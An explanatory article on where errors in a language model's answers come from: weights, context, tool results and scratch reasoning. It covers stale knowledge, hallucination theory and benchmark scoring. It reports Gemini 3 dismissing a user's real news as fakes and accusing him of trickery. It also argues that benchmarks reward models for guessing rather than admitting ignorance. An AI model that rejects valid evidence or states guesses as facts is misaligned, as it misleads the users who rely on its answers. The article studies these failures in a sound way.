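# How information fails in a language model's weights, context window, tool observations and scratch reasoning

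## What are the four sources, and how long does each last?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by computing what is likely to come next. The chat assistants Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google) all run on language models. The information in a model's answer can come from four sources. Training stores a great deal of it in the model. Users and developers supply more in instructions and documents. Tools such as a search engine or a stock database return results. Many models also write out working for their own use before they answer. A mistake from any of these sources can appear in equally fluent prose, so a reader usually can't tell where it began. But the causes and fixes differ, and much of the difference depends on who wrote the information and how long it lasts.

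### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. They do not change while the model is in use, and nothing a user types alters them. To produce an answer, software feeds the model a sequence of tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each round computes

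P(next token | tokens so far, weights)

which leaves information only two ways in. If the number of lamps in a warehouse is neither in the weights nor in the tokens so far, the output can match it only by luck.

Knowledge in the weights is what a model can state without consulting a document or tool. Research papers call it parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. It runs up to the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all five models it compares. The cutoff applies to the model as a whole, but individual facts in the weights have no date or source attached.

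The context window holds the tokens so far, up to the limit a model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000. The developer's standing instructions, all messages and documents, and the answer in progress count towards the limit.

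The model does not retain a conversation between messages, so "working memory" is a fair description of only a single exchange. OpenAI's guide to managing conversations describes each request as "independent and stateless", so the application has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI can also store the history and resend it to the model itself, keeping it for 30 days by default or without that limit in a conversation object. Even then, the model processes the old text again with each request, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

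### Tools and scratch reasoning

A model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format, and other software runs the tool. Google's *Thought Signatures*, a guide for developers who use Gemini, gives an example in which a user asks the model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model writes a call to a function named check_flight. The developer's software runs the function, adds the result ("delayed", with a departure time of 12 PM) to the conversation and runs the model again. The model then writes a call to book_taxi for 10 AM. The software runs that too and reports success, and the model writes its answer to the user.

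A tool observation is the text a tool returns, such as a search result, a file or an error message. An agent is a model run in a loop where it reasons, calls tools and reads their results. Each pass through the loop adds to the context, which *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the agent's working state, made up of observations, constraints, partial progress and open subgoals.

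The 10 AM in Google's example appears in neither the user's request nor the tool's reply. The model had to derive it from "2 hours before" and "12 PM". Most such derivations happen in scratch reasoning, which is text a model writes for its own use before it answers or acts. Companies call it thinking, reasoning or chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude uses it to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. In a sample from Xiaomi's *Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products*, the user asks about the weather and the time in Beijing. In its reasoning, the model writes that these are two requests and that it can call both tools at once, since neither depends on the other.

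OpenAI estimates that the reasoning on a harder problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Users of the large commercial models seldom see the raw text, because OpenAI and Anthropic withhold it and offer at most a summary. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, so someone who checks Claude's reasoning for a mistake is checking a paraphrase.

Tool observations and scratch reasoning enter the model only as tokens in the context window, where they share a limit with the user's messages. Labels mark where each piece starts and what kind it is, though not always as one would expect. In Anthropic's interface, for example, tool results arrive inside messages that carry the user's role. The four sources therefore occupy only two places, with one in the weights and three in the window. As a separate source, "context" means what users and developers put in the window, together with the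 model's earlier answers.

### The parcel example

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to send a desk lamp to a customer in Vietnam. Her first message, which is in the context window, contains a rule, that the agent must not dispatch the parcel until she confirms, and a fact, that the carrier takes six working days. The order form gives a street and a town but no province, so the agent fills in the province from its weights. These are out of date because Vietnam has since redrawn its provinces, a reform that researchers have used to test models for outdated knowledge. At nine o'clock on Tuesday 3 March, the agent queries the stock database, and the tool observation is "14". In its scratch reasoning, the agent counts six working days from Tuesday and gets Wednesday 11 March.

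The counting is correct, but the date may still be wrong because it is based on the parcel leaving on Tuesday. Under the rule, the parcel leaves when the shopkeeper confirms.

The same example illustrates three more terms. Information is stale if it was once true but the world has since changed. The province is stale, and the figure of 14 becomes stale once another customer buys a lamp. An unsupported claim is a statement that nothing in the model's inputs or observations establishes. If the agent writes that the courier has collected the parcel, but no tool has reported a collection, the claim is unsupported even if it is true. A claim's provenance is the source it actually came from, which may differ from the source cited for it. The agent might cite the order form for the whole address, although the province came from the weights.

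| Source | Who writes it | When it becomes fixed | How long it lasts | Who can correct it | Date or sign of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights (the old map) | The training process, from texts by a great many people | At the end of training | As long as that version of the model is in use | The developer, by further training; a user can only add a correction to the context | One cutoff date for the whole model, nothing on single facts |
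| Context (the rule to wait) | Users and developers; the model, in its earlier answers | On sending | As long as software sends it again and it fits in the window | The user or developer, with a new message or an edit to the history | A label for the sender's role; a date only if someone writes one |
| Tool observation (the stock count) | The tool, at the model's request | When the tool replies | As long as the rest of the context, or less if the developer clears old results | The agent, by calling the tool again | A label that ties it to the call; a time only if the tool prints one |
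| Scratch reasoning (the delivery date) | The model | As the model writes it | To the end of the turn; after that, it depends on the model | The model, by writing more; on the main commercial services others can remove it but not rewrite it | A label that marks it as reasoning; no required source for the statements inside |

### When reasoning text survives a turn

How long scratch reasoning lasts is the least settled entry in the table, because model providers have recently changed the rules. The rules depend on what counts as a turn. Anthropic counts a whole tool loop as one turn, which ends only when Claude has finished its response to the user, however many tools it called. Developers must keep the reasoning within a turn. Anthropic requires them to send it back with each tool result, and Google rejects a Gemini 3 request that leaves out the encrypted copy of the reasoning behind a tool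 call in the current turn.

Services usually discarded scratch reasoning between turns. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes an older rule under which the service automatically removed earlier reasoning, so it never reached the model again. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, from when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, also describes discarding reasoning tokens while keeping the visible messages.

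Newer models mostly keep reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic now retains all of it by default on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors, on Claude Haiku 5.5, and on the Fable and Mythos models. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, still lose it. OpenAI began keeping it with GPT-5.6, and Google with Gemini 3.5 Flash, provided the developer sends the encrypted copies back to Google. Developers have to manage the reasoning themselves for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* still instructs them to drop it once a final answer has followed.

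Dropping the reasoning leaves its results in place. In Anthropic's example of a question about the weather in Paris, the tool call, the tool's reply and Claude's answer all remain after the reasoning between them is removed. In the parcel case, a message promising delivery on 11 March would survive into the next turn, but the assumption of a Tuesday dispatch would be lost unless the agent had also stated it in the message. Keeping the reasoning avoids this, but it also keeps the abandoned attempts, and all of it takes up room in the context window. Anthropic says that keeping the reasoning does not harm performance. But OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends keeping it when goals, assumptions and priorities stay stable from turn to turn, and using only the current turn's reasoning when earlier reasoning no longer matters.

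Retained reasoning can also disappear mid-conversation when the model changes, because only certain models can read another model's encrypted reasoning. On Anthropic's own service, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.1 but loses it when it moves the other way. OpenAI carries reasoning over only within a family of models, and not to a less capable member. The request goes through even when the reasoning is lost, so a task that falls back automatically to another model can lose that reasoning without anybody noticing.

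Editing the conversation history has a similar effect. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* describes a check that applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and to newer accounts on several other models. Developers must send reasoning back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it when Claude wrote it. Otherwise the service returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the reasoning. The check is meant to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output, because people had found that doctored conversations could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning. OpenAI applies a comparable rule from GPT-6.2 onwards, and rewriting an earlier tool result is enough to trigger it.

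This makes corrections awkward. Suppose the stock database was wrong, and a developer changes the 14 to a 4 in the stored conversation. The model then loses all the reasoning it wrote after that point, which reasonably removes steps that relied on the 14 but also removes sound ones. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page recommends that developers leave the old text unchanged and append a new message when something changes. The model then keeps its reasoning, and the context window contains both numbers.

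### Two clocks for tools

A tool observation is a copy of information from a file, database or web page, and it doesn't update when the source changes. In the parcel case, the tool returns a stock count of 14 at nine o'clock. The context window still shows 14 when the shopkeeper confirms at eleven, even if customers have bought some of the stock since then. The model has to call the tool again to get the current count.

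A tool's reply may not show how old it is. In Google's flight example, the reply gives a status and a departure time but not when the airline's system supplied them. If the user returns to the conversation that evening, the text will still describe a delayed flight due to leave at noon. A timestamp on each reply would help, but age alone doesn't determine whether information is stale, because some information changes much faster than others. After two hours, a copy of a published book is still fine, but a stock count from a busy shop may be useless.

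The copy can change if a developer supplies a link instead of the content. For images and documents given by web address, Anthropic's check compares the content the address returns. An address that always serves the latest screenshot can return a different picture on the next request. Reasoning that Claude wrote about the earlier picture then fails the check, as if someone had edited the conversation. Anthropic advises developers to upload a fixed copy.

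A copy in the context window can also be removed while the original still exists. Anthropic's *Context editing* lets developers set rules that clear old tool results. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a version that replaces older results with a placeholder but keeps the tool's name and the details of the call. An agent in that position has a record that it looked up the stock, but not of the answer. It can look again, but it will get the current figure, not the one it acted on. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can also re-read its files, but the user's rules may exist only in the context. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue, may leave those rules out. If the summary omits the rule to wait, the parcel agent can't recover it by querying the stock database.

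## Why do models answer from an out-of-date picture of the world?

The parcel agent filled in a province that Vietnam has since merged into another, and its weights could have caused this error in three ways. Training may have ended before the reform. Training may have run past the reform but included little text about it, compared with decades of text using the old names. Or the model may have learned the new provinces but still answer with the old ones when the question contains no date. The wrong address looks the same in all three cases, but switching to a model trained on more recent data is a reliable fix only for the first, and adding a date to the question may be enough to fix the third.

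A model that never saw a change often answers without any hint that its information may be out of date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes asking Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The EU had made that level its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's declared cutoff. The model answered from older, less protective American standards and didn't mention that the rules might have changed.

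### Stated and effective cutoffs

A developer states one cutoff for the whole model, but the model's knowledge of different subjects can end at different dates. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. A model with a stated cutoff of 2023 may give tax advice based on the 2022 tax code.

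To find the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of its most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the text, which it tends to do for text it trained on. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

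As their documentation would suggest, GPT-J and Pythia had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model still matched the 2019 versions best. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org, yet its perplexity was lowest on versions from around January 2020, because other websites had copied Wikipedia's articles.

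Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Each new release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use, contains a good deal of old text. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses near-copies, so several slightly different old versions of an article can remain alongside the current one. A model can therefore have been trained on the latest version of a page and still reproduce an earlier one.

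These models are old, and the method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues used a method that needs only a model's answers. They had the model DeepSeek-V3 extract about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. DeepSeek-V3 also graded each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

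| Model | Cutoff the developer declares | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops that LLMLagBench detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
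| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is a bad way to find it. Declared cutoff dates are more accurate, but a model may have only partial knowledge of a long period before them. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops reflect separate phases of training.

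I̶n̶ their results there is some reason to doubt that explanation.

At least eleven models from nine developers show a drop at 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have changed their training data in the same week. The questions may get harder at that point, or the companies may share a source that has less text from then on. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, since a model trained to decline questions about recent events scores as if it had never read about them.

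### Vietnam's new map

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, the smallest units, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test from this reform, which is suitable because it has an exact date and official tables give the correct answer to every question. The reform also left 11 provinces unchanged while merging the other 52 into 23.

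A model that names the wrong province might be using the old map, or it might just be bad at Vietnamese geography. To distinguish the two, Phan and Nguyen sorted wards by whether the province had changed and whether the ward itself had changed, using the unchanged places as controls. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform answered 73–91% of questions correctly where neither had changed. Where both had changed, they got 0–1% right, and 88–95% of their answers came from the old map. The accuracy on unchanged wards is slightly inflated, because those questions contain the name of the unit and a model can score by repeating it.

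The main experiment asked 67 models short questions about which province an old ward is in, using wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. Every question came in three versions: plain, with a recent date in front ("as of" a month and year), and with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation. Phan and Nguyen counted a model as knowing about the reorganisation if it gave the new province for at least half of these wards when the question mentioned it. Twenty models passed. The true number may be higher, because three other runs had too many empty answers to be counted.

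Most of the 20 models didn't use what they had learned. When asked the plain question, 14 of them named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Adding a date to the question, without mentioning a reform, raised this to 100% for six models. The date helped others less, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (45%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (20%).

The strict count makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its plain answers, but it mentioned the new province in 86% of them, usually after the old one. Answers that give only the old province would mislead a shopkeeper, because nothing in them suggests a change. The share of such answers ranged from 14% to 100% across the 14 models.

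Six models did better on the plain question, led by Muse-Glimmer-30B (55%), Claude Opus 5.5 (52%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (51%). Muse-Glimmer's chat template supplies today's date, and without that date its score fell to 9%. When the question left out the old province, as the shopkeeper's order form does, 19 of the 20 models scored 11% or less.

If a question mentions the reform, a model could guess that a province had merged with its neighbour. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, went from 0% to 43% when the reform was mentioned. A date doesn't give that clue, and with only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models with the same pattern stayed at 1–8%. Improvement with only a date is therefore better evidence that a model already had the knowledge. But adding a date also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly move some unchanged wards into a neighbouring province.

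The plain question names a district that no longer exists, so a model could reasonably take it as a question about the old map and give the old province. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about wards under their new names, with no district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85–93% of answers, so the wording explains much of the effect for those two models. DeepSeek still gave only the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

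Thin coverage may explain another result in the same data. DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer correctly identified the new province for 68–84% of the wards, but the new ward for at most 4% of renamed ones. The merger of provinces was national news, while few texts are likely to mention what became of a particular commune. Phan and Nguyen didn't measure training data, so this explanation is a guess, and so is their suggestion that older text explains the models' preference for the old map.

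Vietnam may be an extreme case. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Hossain and colleagues on people who hold public positions, in which four models knew a later holder but still preferred the earlier one in only about 4–10% of cases. The gap might exist because an address appears in far more documents than an official's name does.

### Where the date goes

Many applications put today's date in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Phan and Nguyen compared this with putting the date in the question itself. They planned the comparison after seeing the main results, and ran each condition once on 80 addresses without a province.

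With scratch reasoning off, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers, even when the system prompt included "today is" and the date. All eight models tested with both versions gave fewer such answers when the question included an "as of" date instead, and GPT-6's share fell by 74 percentage points. Seven of the eight still gave only the old province in 10–86% of answers. With reasoning on, seven of eight models stopped giving these answers when the date was in the question, but GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still gave them 70–78% of the time when it was in the system prompt.

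Position and wording both seem to matter. Moving the "today is" sentence into the question helped six of eight models, but putting the "as of" wording in the system prompt helped only three and made one worse. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt sets the current time, while a date in the question sets the period the answer should cover. The size of any one effect is uncertain because, by their calculation, 80 addresses can reveal only differences of about 20 points or more, and results shifted by up to 10 points when they repeated some runs.

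Agents did no better when Phan and Nguyen offered them a date tool without telling them to use it. Five of six models never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

The opposite instruction, to answer as if the model's knowledge ended in an earlier year, is also unreliable. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* with 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, setting the supposed cutoff at or before the year of the event, so the right answer was always no. The model answered correctly 72% of the time on average, and 89.5% when the prompt also made it restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years. A model can evidently know when events happened and still not reliably leave out those after a given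 year.

### Old answers and invented ones

When a model names the wrong person for a post, that person may have held it in the past or may never have held it. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these errors apart by asking six small open models 3,511 questions about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something. They compared each answer with a dated list of holders from the public database Wikidata.

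Llama 2, which has a training cutoff of September 2022, gave three kinds of wrong answer. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff, so the cutoff alone can't explain the error. Elbadry and colleagues call this stale recall. For another club, NK Lokomotiva, the model gave a name that appears nowhere in the list of coaches, which they count as confabulation, or invention.

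They then looked inside the models. As a model computes an answer, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activations at the start of the answer, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. They rated probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Probes that separated stale recall from invention scored 0.89 to 0.99 on facts they hadn't trained on. Probes for whether a fact had changed since training scored 0.83 to 0.95, while methods based on a model's confidence averaged 0.49 to 0.57.

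Confidence is an unreliable way to detect outdated answers because a model can give a stale name almost as confidently as a correct one. The researchers measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for invented ones, so confidence gives some indication of which kind of error has occurred. But the model was more confident in 31% of its stale answers than in a typical correct one. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either, because the model tends to repeat the same outdated name.

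A model's weights can't contain a change that happened after training, so a probe that detects one must be picking up something that goes along with change. Follow-up tests by Elbadry and colleagues point to competition between several names for the same post. Their results come from models with 2 to 9 billion weights and only 18 to 190 stale answers per model. A probe also needs access to activations, which users of commercial services don't have.

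### When the model rejects the date

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model's pre-training data ended in 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he told the model that the date was 17 November 2025, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

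Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. With search on, the model confirmed the headlines he had given it and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." Models have no internal clock, so unless the date is in the context, they can only infer it from their training data. Real news from after the training cutoff can look as improbable to them as fake news.

This was one conversation, and the account depends on Karpathy's own posts. But he wasn't the only person to notice the problem, and search didn't always correct it. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026), jefftk wrote that Gemini 3.0 Pro had trouble accepting changes since its training and seemed to treat them as "a giant hypothetical". When he asked who leads the US Department of War, it answered reasonably, but in its scratch reasoning it took search results from 2026 as a sign of satire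 or an alternate reality.

### Retraining and editing

Retraining can teach a model about a change it has never seen, but it is expensive, and Pęzik and colleagues point to the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data damages what the model already knew. Even after retraining, the model may not use the new fact. Of the 13 Claude releases in Phan and Nguyen's test, the four oldest didn't know about the Vietnamese reform. The nine later ones did, but only two of them gave the new province alone for more than 10% of the wards on the plain question.

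Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact, without a full round of training. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places the former province of Bình Dương in Ho Chi Minh City. Unlike a database, the model's weights have no province record where one change could update every linked address. The model may have learned from many separate documents that the commune of Bình Mỹ is in Bình Dương, and the edit can leave that association intact. To give the commune's current address, the model would have to combine that association with the new fact, and it may answer without doing so.

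Other consequences can't be deduced from the edited fact. For example, Bình Mỹ is now part of a ward named Bình Cơ, a name that doesn't follow from the merger of the provinces. The developer would have to add it separately, along with thousands of others. Researchers do test whether edits spread to related facts, but Phan and Nguyen note that many of these tests use made-up changes, and that even one test that uses real changes inserts each as an independent fact.

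Agents that keep written notes can also rely on outdated information, even though notes are much easier to change than weights. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information made an old note invalid. Models that recognised a note as outdated didn't always act on the update, and models had particular trouble with changes that should have invalidated other notes.

Phan and Nguyen leave open whether editing or further training can change which map a model uses by default, but a developer can put the current fact in the context window. Given a passage from after the reform, the small models that had no information about it answered 71–98% of questions correctly. When the context also included an old passage, 14–30% of their answers were outdated, so the developer also has to keep old documents out.

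## Why do weights supply false facts or fail to supply true ones?

The parcel agent's province was correct once, but models also state things that were never true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

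Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a model trained to imitate text will produce some hallucinations even if the text contains no errors. They also argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training models not to hallucinate.

### Why imitating text produces errors

The proof is about base models. Developers train a base model to predict a huge collection of text, then use post-training to turn it into an assistant.

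Predicting text well and stating facts correctly are different goals. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working properly, but if a program makes up whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false.

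The proof starts by comparing writing with judging. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and a judge has to label each. Any base model can serve as the judge, by labelling a statement true if the model's probability for it is above a set cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

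A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a percent.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Here, δ is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off. Training on text tends to make δ small, because if the two shares differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would make it predict the text better.

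The proof needs this term because a model that always writes "I don't know" never makes errors. Such a model has a large δ because it is a poor imitation of text in which people state birthdays.

The next step is to estimate how often a base model lacks the information it needs. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess someone's birthday if it isn't in the training data. Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%.

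Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts using the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. If the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the singleton rate is 20%. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about one question in five will be about someone whose birthday is not in the training data.

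For those people, the model gives every date roughly the same low probability. When it is used to classify dates as true or false, it labels them all false, which is wrong for the half that are true, or 10% of all cases. Doubling this gives an error rate of about 20% when the model writes.

The full theorem also subtracts a correction for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is about 18%, less δ. With one million it is under 8%, and with 10,000 the theorem guarantees no minimum. The round figure of 20% holds only for very large training sets.

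The singletons, facts the model has seen only once, are used only to estimate how many facts it has never seen. The result does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that an ideal learner could get close to the minimum error rate, so seeing a fact once can be enough in principle. A real model that needs to see it several times would make more errors.

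The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors. The errors in real data would probably add to the model's own, so the bound is still a minimum in that respect.

### What the proof leaves out

Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a base model to get wrong the many facts that appear more than once in the training data. Their example is the titles of academic papers, since even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave the wrong title and year. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack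 the capacity to store every title along with everything else, which would be a different cause from the one in the proof.

More training data won't necessarily solve the problem of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which may leave some repeated facts with only one appearance.

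The proof's most important limit is that it doesn't apply to finished assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can also reduce errors while making a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. Something other than the proof must therefore explain why assistants still hallucinate.

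### Facts the model has but doesn't produce

A model can also fail to give a fact that it learned from many documents. Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the best-known case in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

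A model probably fails to name a film star from the mother's name because it learns to predict later tokens from earlier ones, and an article about a film star usually gives the star's name before the mother's. Its training text therefore has many examples of predicting the mother's name from the star's, but very few of the reverse.

Unlike an unseen birthday, the answer to a reversed question follows from a fact the model has already learned. The proof assumes that facts are independent, which isn't true here, so it doesn't show that this error is unavoidable. Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a statement when it was in the context window. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both its normal order and a reversed order that kept names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

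Most models that knew about Vietnam's reform likewise needed a cue before they gave the new province alone.

Scratch reasoning sometimes helps a model retrieve information that it misses when it answers directly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. Models read such a word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so the letters aren't separate in the input. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, they differed in how they used it. Reasoning can also make errors worse if a model uses later steps to justify a false first answer.

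### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, discourage developers from doing this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores none. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

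Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. If each correct answer earns a point and false answers lose nothing, the model that guesses scores 70 and the one that declines scores 60, even though 30 of the guesses are false.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

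p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should decline, because it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would match a threshold of two-thirds.)

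Under this rule the guesser in the example scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the cautious model keeps its 60.

They want the threshold stated openly, because otherwise a model has to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. They also want it in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. A separate hallucination test wouldn't help much if every other test still rewarded guessing.

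*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) agrees with the general argument but finds it stronger for multiple-choice questions. A blind guess on a four-option MMLU question scores 0.25 points on average. On an open question, a model gains little from guessing unless it has some idea of the answer. A blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so right-or-wrong grading gives a model almost no incentive to guess in the case the proof covers. Kalai and colleagues could reply that even a tiny gain favours guessing if wrong answers lose no points.

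It is also unclear how strongly benchmarks affect training. The effect is direct if developers train models on a benchmark's questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* discusses this for GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Otherwise, the effect depends on developers preferring versions of a model that score well. Kalai and colleagues support their argument with a survey of benchmarks. An experiment that changed the grading, retrained a model and counted its hallucinations would be better evidence.

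Any confidence threshold for answering is somewhat arbitrary, since the harm from an error depends on the user and the task. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful replies such as "sometime in autumn". A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

### Accuracy and willingness to decline

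A closed-book test gives a model no documents or tools, so its answers must come from the weights. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents one built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers.

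The score is 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions. Each error cancels one correct answer, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.5. They also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

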